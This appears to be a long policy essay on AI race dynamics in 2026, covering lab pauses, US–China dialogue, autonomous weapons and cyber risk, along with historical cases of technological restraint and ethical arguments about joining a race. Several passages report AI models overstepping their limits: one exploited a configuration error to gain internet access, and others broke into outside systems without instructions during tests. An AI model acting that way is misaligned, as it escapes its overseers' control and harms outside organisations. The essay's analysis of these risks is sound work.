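1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

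Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone without slowing down. Altman and Musk responded favourably. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Later that month an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access.

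On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a new 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the state of the art, during which the company will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

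UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued during the delay, which made up some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety, security and related work, and more than a hundred other employees were following them.

### Matched, ignored or used

The table sets the main acts of restraint that autumn beside the main releases.

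| Date in 2026 | Holding back | Releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 1 October | OpenAI's pause ends | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
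| 18 November | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| By 19 November | | OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its training delay | |

Rivals quickly matched the least demanding measure, which was to admit evaluators. OpenAI promised to do so on the same terms as Anthropic, and a voluntary accord between the White House and leading technology companies recommended something similar. However, thezvi reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given evaluators all the access an employee would have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

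There is much less evidence that rivals slow down when one of them does. OpenAI paused twice in response to its own agents' behaviour, not to anything Anthropic had done. When Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI replied within hours by proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass people, which developers could relax as safety methods improved. It did not announce another pause of its own.

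Still, OpenAI had paused in September without knowing its rivals' standards, and wrote that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that simply obeyed the law of following-the-evil would have waited for its rivals to act first. The disadvantage was probably modest, since the pause lasted less than two weeks.

Google continued to release models, and Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Neon in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, twelve days before Amodei's second essay. Google's figures, reported in Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* ("Google's new AI to rival Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol"), put Neon at 61 on an index that combines several tests of ability, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at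 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57.

The dates cannot establish that Google took advantage of the others' restraint, although it looks that way and the invitation reading predicts it. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model 18 days after Amodei's September essay, far too soon to have trained it in response. Companies also tend to release the larger and smaller versions of a model close together. It would be better evidence if Google had decided after September to enlarge a training run or start one earlier, but only Google would know that.

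Release dates are also poor evidence of restraint. Anthropic released its new models on time while delaying a training run that nobody outside the company could see. Conversely, a company could stop releasing models but keep training more powerful ones for its own use.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's personal blog, complains that no outsider ever saw Anthropic's original November date or will see the new run begin. The delay was also already public, because Anthropic had told investors, in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares, that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. It listed this among the risks to its business. The blogger accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risks. This is a good reason to believe Anthropic, but Google cannot use it to judge when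 it is safe to slow down too.

In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. If so, rivals gained ground simply by continuing at their usual speed, and that prospect is enough to make a company reluctant to pause.

Critics also doubt the motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It later raised about $81 billion in November, the largest such sale ever. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies more time for safety without losing their commercial advantage. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a rule that keeps everyone in their current position, but that doesn't make the rule a bad one. Karpf agrees that competition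 is making the risks worse, and concludes that companies should not set the rules themselves.

Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough. He wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one, several times longer than Anthropic's self-imposed wait. The difference gives a rough idea of how much restraint he thinks his company can sustain alone.

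### Washington and Beijing

The company leaders' strongest reason for not stopping is China, so the aims of the American and Chinese governments matter. American officials have mostly talked about winning. President Trump has called AI safeguards a threat to American technological leadership, and his administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Companies have used the same language when lobbying. In a submission to the government that year, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

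In 2017 China's government announced that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese officials talk about cooperation more often than American ones do, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites research by the legal scholar Angela Zhang that describes China's AI rules as "strategically lenient", so that domestic firms are not held back in the global race.

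Both governments want AI for their economies and armed forces, and each would want it even if the other did not exist, so neither looks much like a reluctant follower. Each can also cite the other when someone at home asks for stricter rules, much as Ovchinnikov cited the Americans when he wanted money for Soviet biology.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the dangers of AI. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what the Americans call "super intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange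 was due by November.

In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Asian and Pacific leaders were gathering on the 18th and 19th. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides want to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. Bessent added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

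None of these aims would make either country build more slowly. The incident channel could still be useful, because a government whose computers are attacked by another country's AI agents needs to know whether anyone ordered the attack. In 2026, models from several American companies broke into outside systems without instructions. A government that mistook such an accident for a deliberate operation might attack in return, so the channel would address one way the security dilemma could turn dangerous.

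### Whether giving up regulation buys a lead

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. He grants, for the sake of argument, that countries are competing, and asks whether deregulation would make them safer. He thinks the belief depends on three assumptions, all false: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that the lead is worth the added danger.

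He counters the first with a comparison in which the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a rival catches up that fast, a country that gives up its safeguards gains a few months' lead but still faces the danger. He counters the second with a trial of an American framework for managing AI risks, in which 67% of participants said it had streamlined their work. He also cites a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups that joined a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

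His third argument is that deregulation would do harm. In the near term, he expects weaker rules to help hostile governments spread false information and break into computer systems. Later, weaker rules could give small groups the means to make biological weapons, and eventually lead countries to deploy AI that nobody can control. A rival's restraint would not remove these dangers, because a country's own companies would create them.

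His conclusion is stronger than the figures on the first two points support. Sandboxes often relax the usual rules, so we can't infer much from their success about how burdensome strict rules are. AI companies also report that safety slows them down. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and OpenAI says its September pause was costly. Both have a reason to advertise their sacrifices, but a company has less freedom to exaggerate in a legal filing for investors.

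The 2% gap is also out of date. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its best model scored about 46 on an index where Claude Opus 5.5 then scored 58 and Neon later scored 61. This is a different measure, so it can't show exactly how the gap has changed, but it does not suggest that America's lead has vanished. A lead of a few months may also last longer than it used to, and could even grow, if AI speeds up the building of the next AI, as Amodei believes it now does.

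None of this shows that weak regulation produced the American lead. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese companies regardless of the rules American companies had to follow. Amodei wants to keep those restrictions and slow down AI development at home, and thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei says. If they are right, the United States is far enough ahead to adopt safety rules. The case against such rules is strongest in a close race between two countries with the same chips, where a few weeks of testing might decide who gets ahead.

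### Weapons that choose their own targets

In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and a colleague explained the new principles by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should win it.

That is an argument for matching a rival state. But Google was also competing with other American companies for military contracts, and OpenAI had dropped its own general ban on military uses a year earlier. Google may instead have changed its rules to keep up with these competitors and avoid losing contracts, and its public explanation fits either motive.

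Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control, are the most disputed military use of AI. Some defenders argue that these weapons are coming regardless of the law, so it is better to adapt the law than to have armies ignore it. O'Connell (2023), in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, disagrees, arguing that the limits on killing rest on moral principles, such as the right to life, which new technology cannot change. In her view, governments that stretch the law to fit their weapons create confusion about what it requires, which makes violations more likely. She therefore thinks supporters of a ban should persist even if the United States, Russia and China keep blocking one.

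O'Connell's argument is about what the law should be, and it would hold even if every army bought these weapons. It resembles the position of people who opposed destroying embryos no matter what laboratories abroad were doing. It is less useful to a general who accepts her principles but expects to face an enemy who does not.

The general's problem is real, because armies can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that finds its own target can carry on without the link. Once one side has such drones, the other may feel that it needs them too. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a drone needs a human operator, because the difference may be entirely in its software. If the weapons also favoured attack, the situation would be close to Jervis's doubly dangerous case.

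But even if some armies will inevitably use some autonomous weapons, governments can still decide which targets the weapons may attack, where, and how closely a person must supervise them. The United States argues that the technology could reduce civilian deaths, which is a reason to want it whether or not a rival has it. The three great powers that have resisted a ban are among the countries most able to build these weapons, so when their officials call the weapons inevitable, they are partly describing their own plans.

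### Finding flaws before attackers do

Protection seems more promising in computer security. An AI model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's makers repair it or help a criminal break in. The outcome depends on who learns of the flaw first and how quickly the makers and users act.

OpenAI tried to give defenders a head start. In September 2026 it judged that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its own safety rules. It limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It plans to widen access in stages. In November Google likewise offered a cyber version of Neon to trusted defenders first.

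A discovery that OpenAI disclosed in October shows how this can help. While testing its own defences, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. An attacker with a similar model could have found the flaw first.

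The example also shows the limits of a head start. The fix had existed for months without reaching users. Many organisations are slow to install updates even after release, and attackers need only one unrepaired flaw. Staged access therefore works only if defenders can find and fix the important flaws before a rival company, a foreign government or a thief has an equally capable model, which leaves them little time if competitors are only months behind.

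Testing these abilities has already caused harm. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests, according to the companies. Some of the tests were badly set up and left the models connected to the internet. The companies needed to know what their models could do in order to guard against it, but the break-ins were equivalent to laboratory leaks and count against premise 4, that counter-research reduces the harm.

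So far the damage has been small, and a repaired flaw is a lasting benefit. Publishing repairs is also one of the few responses to a dangerous rival that can make the rival safer, because the rival can install the update too. A government that publishes a repair gives up its own chance to use the flaw against anyone who installs the update. When a government stockpiles flaws instead, its rivals cannot tell whether it means to defend itself or to attack.

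## Whether someone will build it anyway, and whether that justifies joining in

Sam Altman argued for what became OpenAI by saying that AI was coming anyway, so someone other than Google should build it first. Scientists and officials have reasoned similarly about nuclear and biological weapons. They predict that someone will build the technology anyway, and conclude that it is therefore acceptable to help. That conclusion could be wrong even if the prediction is right.

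### The case for inevitability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general form of this prediction in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and elsewhere. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, he hypothesises that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided they keep doing science and developing technology. This is plausible, because if one generation leaves a capability undeveloped, the next can still develop it, and over many centuries somebody will probably want to.

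But the conjecture has no deadline. If nobody has built something after 500 years, a believer can still reply that somebody will build it later. This makes the conjecture little help to a government deciding whether to start a programme this year. It also leaves open the order in which technologies arrive, and a world that has a good vaccine before anyone engineers the virus is much safer than one that gets the virus first. The conjecture supports premise 1 of the argument for following, that someone will pursue the technology, but not premise 2, that our restraint will not change that, because restraint could still cause a long delay.

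Liu's more detailed argument concerns what he calls "ruin-causing knowledge" (致毁知识), the core principles and techniques that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction or cause a comparable disaster, such as nuclear fission and gene editing. Knowledge falls into this category because of how much damage it could do, whatever its discoverers intended. Otto Hahn, for example, was doing responsible research when he split uranium, and he won a Nobel Prize for it.

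Liu starts from four premises:

1. The benefits of frontier technology cannot offset its harms. Nuclear medicine, however good, does not make up for a nuclear war.
2. Nobody can undo the growth of knowledge. A government can destroy its nuclear weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them.
3. People tend to apply what they know.
4. Research feeds itself. Discoveries create new needs as well as meeting old ones, and curiosity, competition and investment keep scientists going.

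He concludes that under the present system of science and markets, countries cannot expand knowledge in general while holding back the ruinous kind. Unless they change the system, the danger will accumulate until disaster is certain. Bans are also difficult because nobody can tell that a line of research is dangerous until related discoveries have made it unstoppable. Ethical codes and national laws do not bind every laboratory in the world, and it takes only one to make a discovery.

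The claim that nobody can undo knowledge is nearly right. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi pointed out that weapons designers rely on skills they learn from one another and never fully write down, so a country that stopped for a generation could lose some of its ability to build a bomb. American laboratories had this trouble in the 2000s with Fogbank, a secret material used in some of their warheads. They had kept few records of how to make it and most of the people who knew had left, so they managed to make it again only after a long delay.

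Liu's conclusion that disaster is certain also assumes that the risk does not shrink. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, because defences and institutions improve as well, the total never rises above about 18%. Liu thinks the yearly risk is rising. That is possible, but it does not follow from his four premises.

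Altman took inevitability as a reason to join in, but Liu thinks disaster is inevitable only if the system stays as it is, so he wants to change it, for instance by licensing scientists who work in dangerous fields. He also warns of a "trap" in which a country concentrates on beating its rival and does not notice that the way they are competing is a bigger threat than the rival. He writes that the Manhattan Project was responsible innovation for a country that feared a Nazi bomb, but that for humanity as a whole nothing could be less responsible.

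### States that gave up the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a good test of the claim that people tend to apply what they know, because many governments considered building them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored the possibility. Seventeen launched a weapons programme, or sixteen according to another summary of the paper, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. So about two thirds of the 31 countries never got the bomb.

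Sweden had strong reasons to get a nuclear bomb, because it belonged to no alliance and the Soviet Union was just across the Baltic. Swedish defence scientists began studying the bomb in 1945, and by the late 1950s the country had uranium, a reactor programme and enough expertise to build a bomb within several years. The head of the armed forces was in favour, but the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against it. The government put off the decision and meanwhile allowed only what it called research on protection against nuclear attack, which included a good deal of work that would have been useful for making a bomb.

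During the 1960s the armed forces lost interest, partly because a bomb would have taken money from their other weapons. Swedish leaders also came to think that a small arsenal might make the country a target, and that the United States would probably not let the Soviet Union overrun it. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, even though the Soviet Union was building more weapons than ever. Sweden is an imperfect counterexample to the law because its leaders expected American protection, even if nobody had promised it. But a country that felt compelled to match the Soviet Union would not have waited twenty years and then given up.

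South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs and then destroyed them. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after he took office in 1989 and revealed the programme to parliament in 1993. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the threat that had justified the bombs was fading. His government also wanted to end the country's isolation, and some critics suspect that it did not want a black majority government to inherit the weapons. South Africa stopped as the threat receded, as a reluctant follower should, though that was not its only reason.

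Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls this outcome "hardly inevitable" and points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. It had no effective verification, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, among others, stayed out of it. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have no nuclear weapons now.

Fear that the bomb would spread may have helped to stop it from spreading. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* says that a civilian nuclear programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Those two obstacles exist largely because worried governments introduced policies to create them. The prediction that nuclear power would spread the bomb was therefore partly a "self-defeating prophecy". A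 government that expects a danger can try to prevent it, but is less likely to try if it believes that nothing will work.

Premise 1 still holds, since it requires only one party to pursue the technology, but most of the countries that considered following did not.

### Technologies that people left alone

The record is not limited to nuclear weapons. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected abandoned and delayed technologies, and Maas reports about 160 candidate cases, many of which need more research. He describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022):

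- Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Nobody built it.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for contaminating territory.
- The United States dropped plans for a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and for several kinds of missile defence in space.
- Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early computer network resembling the internet.

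Some of these technologies failed because they looked unworkable, too expensive or unnecessary, and others because of rivalry between officials. Maas thinks that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases. Those cases matter most here, because dropping a useless weapon does not show restraint.

Some of the abandoned technologies have also come back. Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 and has tested it since. In 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system with interceptors in space, decades after the United States cancelled its earlier plans for them. We would expect this if Bostrom's conjecture is right. But the world went without either weapon for decades, and a delay that long is valuable.

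Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable ones that people have slowed down because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much of medicine. Such restraint can also lead to deaths. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

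She also points out that people often take a long time to develop useful technologies, even when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. If the chance to save so many people did not lead anyone to develop penicillin faster, the economic forces that supposedly make technology inevitable must be weaker than people think.

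Grace's examples are better evidence against inevitability in general than against the law of following-the-evil. A regulator who delays a vaccine does not fear that a hostile country will get it first. Penicillin had almost no rival developers in the 1930s, and Britain and the United States produced it quickly once the Second World War made it valuable to armies.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. One candidate is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth between $1 trillion and $10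 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no government has deployed it on a large scale. A small American company, Make Sunsets, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, and Mexico responded by announcing a ban rather than starting a programme of its own.

### Why races are easier to remember

Maas explains why people underestimate how common restraint is. New weapons and failed treaties are dramatic and leave plenty of records, while a proposal that nobody carried out gets little mention or is never recorded. People who come across an abandoned technology tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

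A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose governments consider 100 dangerous technologies, race to build 20 and quietly drop the other 80. If historians record every race but only a tenth of the technologies that were dropped, they know of 20 races and 8 cases of restraint. It then looks as if 71% of dangerous technologies lead to races, when only 20% did.

A researcher who looks for restraint can make the opposite mistake. Maas and Grace searched for technologies that people had left alone, so their count doesn't measure how often this happens. Their lists also contain doubtful cases. Maas writes that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because Americans came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

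Bleek's list of countries is more useful for this purpose because it covers every country known to have considered the bomb, both those that built it and those that gave up. It probably still misses some countries that considered the bomb briefly and left no trace, which would make restraint look rarer than it was. It also covers only one technology, which was unusually expensive. Maas himself warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. A single institution often controlled the projects that were abandoned. Many of them would have taken a long time to pay off, with nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next.

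### George's job offer

Suppose, though, that somebody really will build the technology. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case that resembles the law of following-the-evil but concerns one man's career. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the work more zealously.

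Utilitarians think people should do whatever has the best overall consequences, so they seem bound to tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer.

George's case is weaker support for a company that builds dangerous technology than it may appear, because he would reduce the harm by working less energetically than the other man. A company that says it must stay ahead of reckless competitors has to work at least as energetically as they do, so it can do good only by being more careful or by influencing them. That might work, but it is a different argument and needs its own evidence.

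The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" in a 1975 paper of that name. People who use it may mean that their own contribution is too small to matter, or that someone else would make it if they did not.

Glover argued against the idea that small contributions do not matter by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each villager has a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has robbed somebody of a meal. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could make their raid harmless by sharing out the theft. Each of them has still taken a hundred beans and is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole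 lunch. An engineer who designs one small part of a weapon is likewise responsible for a share of the harm it does.

This does not answer the objection that someone else would do the work instead. If a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting to replace anyone who drops out, the villagers lose their lunch whatever one bandit decides. Whether that excuses a bandit who takes part depends partly on how certain it is that he would be replaced.

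### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a weapons project will do 100 units of harm if somebody fills a key post and none if nobody does. If there is a 90% chance that someone else would take the job, refusing it lowers the expected harm from 100 units to 90. That reduction matters a great deal if the harm is a war.

Refusal also delays the work. If the employer needs a year to find a replacement and a year's delay prevents 5 units of harm, the expected harm falls by a further 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 units, to 85.5.

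George's colleague would object that the replacement is worse. Let K be the harm the project does if the keener man takes the job, before subtracting the value of the delay. Refusing is still better if 0.9 × (K − 5) is less than 100, which means K is below about 116. The keener man would have to make the project at least 16% more harmful before George did any good by joining. But if only consequences matter, and the keener man is certain to accept and can start at once, George should join even if his rival is only slightly worse. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the chance of replacement is 90% or 100%, and somebody who wants the job has a motive to round up.

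Thilo Hagendorff makes a similar point in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*. He thinks researchers who say "someone else will" should instead say that someone else might. He adds that people imitate one another's moral behaviour, so a researcher who abstains may persuade others to do the same.

Refusing a job can prevent much more harm if it influences others to refuse too. Suppose ten other people could do the job and each has a 20% chance of accepting it. The chance that at least one accepts is about 89%. If one person's refusal lowers each of the others' chances of accepting to 15%, the overall chance falls to about 80%. The refusal then averts about a fifth of the expected harm instead of a tenth.

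The evidence for imitation is indirect, since the studies Hagendorff cites concern things like solar panels and diet, not dangerous research. His own examples are mixed. The makers of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew it soon after its release, but other websites continued to offer it. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse, while other organisations were putting similar tools online. An example also has to be visible to have any effect. Joseph Rotblat had to conceal his reason for leaving Los Alamos, so his departure set no example.

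Some people are harder to replace than others. Atiyah and colleagues quote Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, who thought technicians did more than generals to drive the nuclear arms race, because they kept proposing new or improved warheads. If he was right, a scientist who has not yet suggested a weapon has more influence than one who joins a project with thousands of staff. On the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called on scientists in all countries to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. He thought individuals could still make a difference by withholding their skills.

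### Integrity

Williams had a deeper objection, which would apply even if the replacement were certain. He thought that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and less responsible for what others do because they refused. Utilitarianism treats George's opposition to these weapons as one preference among many, even in his own decision. He must set it aside whenever, given what the other chemist would do, taking the job leads to a better outcome. Williams argued that this attacks George's integrity, because it cuts him off from the convictions his life is built on.

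An obvious objection is that George is putting his own integrity ahead of the lives of people the weapons might kill. This has some force, and Williams did not think integrity should always come first. In another of his examples, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and all twenty will die if he refuses. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. But Jim can see the people he would save and knows they will live, whereas George has only his colleague's guess about how another chemist will behave over many years.

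The objection also suits individuals better than governments. A chemist can refuse a job on grounds of conscience and leave others to defend the country, but a prime minister is responsible for defending it.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives several reasons in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* why an AI developer might drop out of a race even if it expects others to continue. It might slightly reduce the pressure on them. It might want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would act. Or it might decide that being the one to destroy humanity is unacceptable, even if somebody else is going to do it anyway. Only the first reason depends on influencing the others. He adds that a developer that drops out can still do safety research and share it, although its rivals will remain as dangerous as before.

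He also argues that the race to superintelligence may be an assurance game. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country wins the race, 60% if its competitor wins, and 10% if both go slowly. If the competitor is sure to rush, the country has a reason to rush too. But if the competitor would have waited, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk.

### Joy and Kurzweil

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for a much broader refusal. In his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he feared that genetic engineering, robots and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of molecules) could produce things that copy themselves and spread out of control. A country needs large factories or rare materials to make nuclear weapons, but Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough for these technologies. Atiyah and colleagues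 quote his conclusion that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", which meant limiting both the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy did not believe that defences would work and drew hope from arms control instead. One of his examples was the American decision to give up biological weapons. The example is awkward because the United States still had nuclear weapons, so it could live with the Soviet Union secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. A country that gave up research on self-copying machines might have no such alternative if a rival carried on.

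The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that broad relinquishment would deprive people of enormous benefits, including treatments for disease, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce it. He argued that even then it would fail, because it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would carry on, and leave the scientists who might have developed defences without the knowledge and tools they needed. He pointed to computer viruses, which had not destroyed the internet because programmers kept producing defences against them.

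Kurzweil's comparison is too comforting. A company can send a software update to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce, and people may die in the meantime. But his point about defenders is a strong argument against banning whole fields of research, because somebody who wants to make a vaccine against an engineered virus has to understand genetic engineering. They don't have to make the most dangerous virus they can think of, so the argument justifies much less than joining a race.

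Kurzweil accepted this. He supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In October 2005, just after scientists published the genome of the 1918 flu virus, which killed tens of millions of people, he and Joy wrote in The New York Times that publishing it was extremely foolish. They wanted governments to agree on limits to publishing such information and called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses.

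## What arms control and research rules can do about the pattern

Joy and Kurzweil wanted governments to agree on limits. A government that believes it must follow a rival won't accept a limit just because the limit is sensible. A treaty or research rule can help by making one of the premises behind that belief false, or by showing the government that one of them already is.

### Promises that depend on the other side

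Conditional restraint undermines premise 2, the claim that our restraint will not change what the rival does. In the earlier assurance game, a side got a payoff of 3 if both held back, 1 if both built and 0 if it held back alone. Suppose each side's promise takes effect only when the other's does, and each can detect a breach in time to respond. Then neither side has to hold back alone for long, so each is in effect choosing between 3 and 1 and needs little trust to choose restraint.

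Treaties often contain such conditions. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force only after 65 countries had ratified it, and a member can leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. But a condition can be too strict. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never come into force because several of them have refused. Most governments have kept to it anyway, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea announced any nuclear tests.

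The most ambitious attempt came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and offered to give them up. In March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. OSTI's *international control* explains that the plan relied less on inspection than on this ownership. This avoids having to judge a country's intentions, because if only the authority may enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

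Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, countries would first establish the authority, and only then would bomb production stop and the United States destroy its existing bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to EBSCO, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the plan took effect, and rejected international control of its own facilities and the loss of its veto.

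Each order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by dividing a large exchange into small matched steps. If a concession worth 100 units is split into 20 equal steps, the side that moves first risks only 5 units at a time. Matching the steps was difficult in 1946 because the United States would have been giving up bombs and the Soviet Union the secrecy of its plants. American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb after the last one was destroyed, and American bomber crews would still have known where the Soviet plants were after the inspectors left.

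In December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept them from taking effect.

A better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Decades later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

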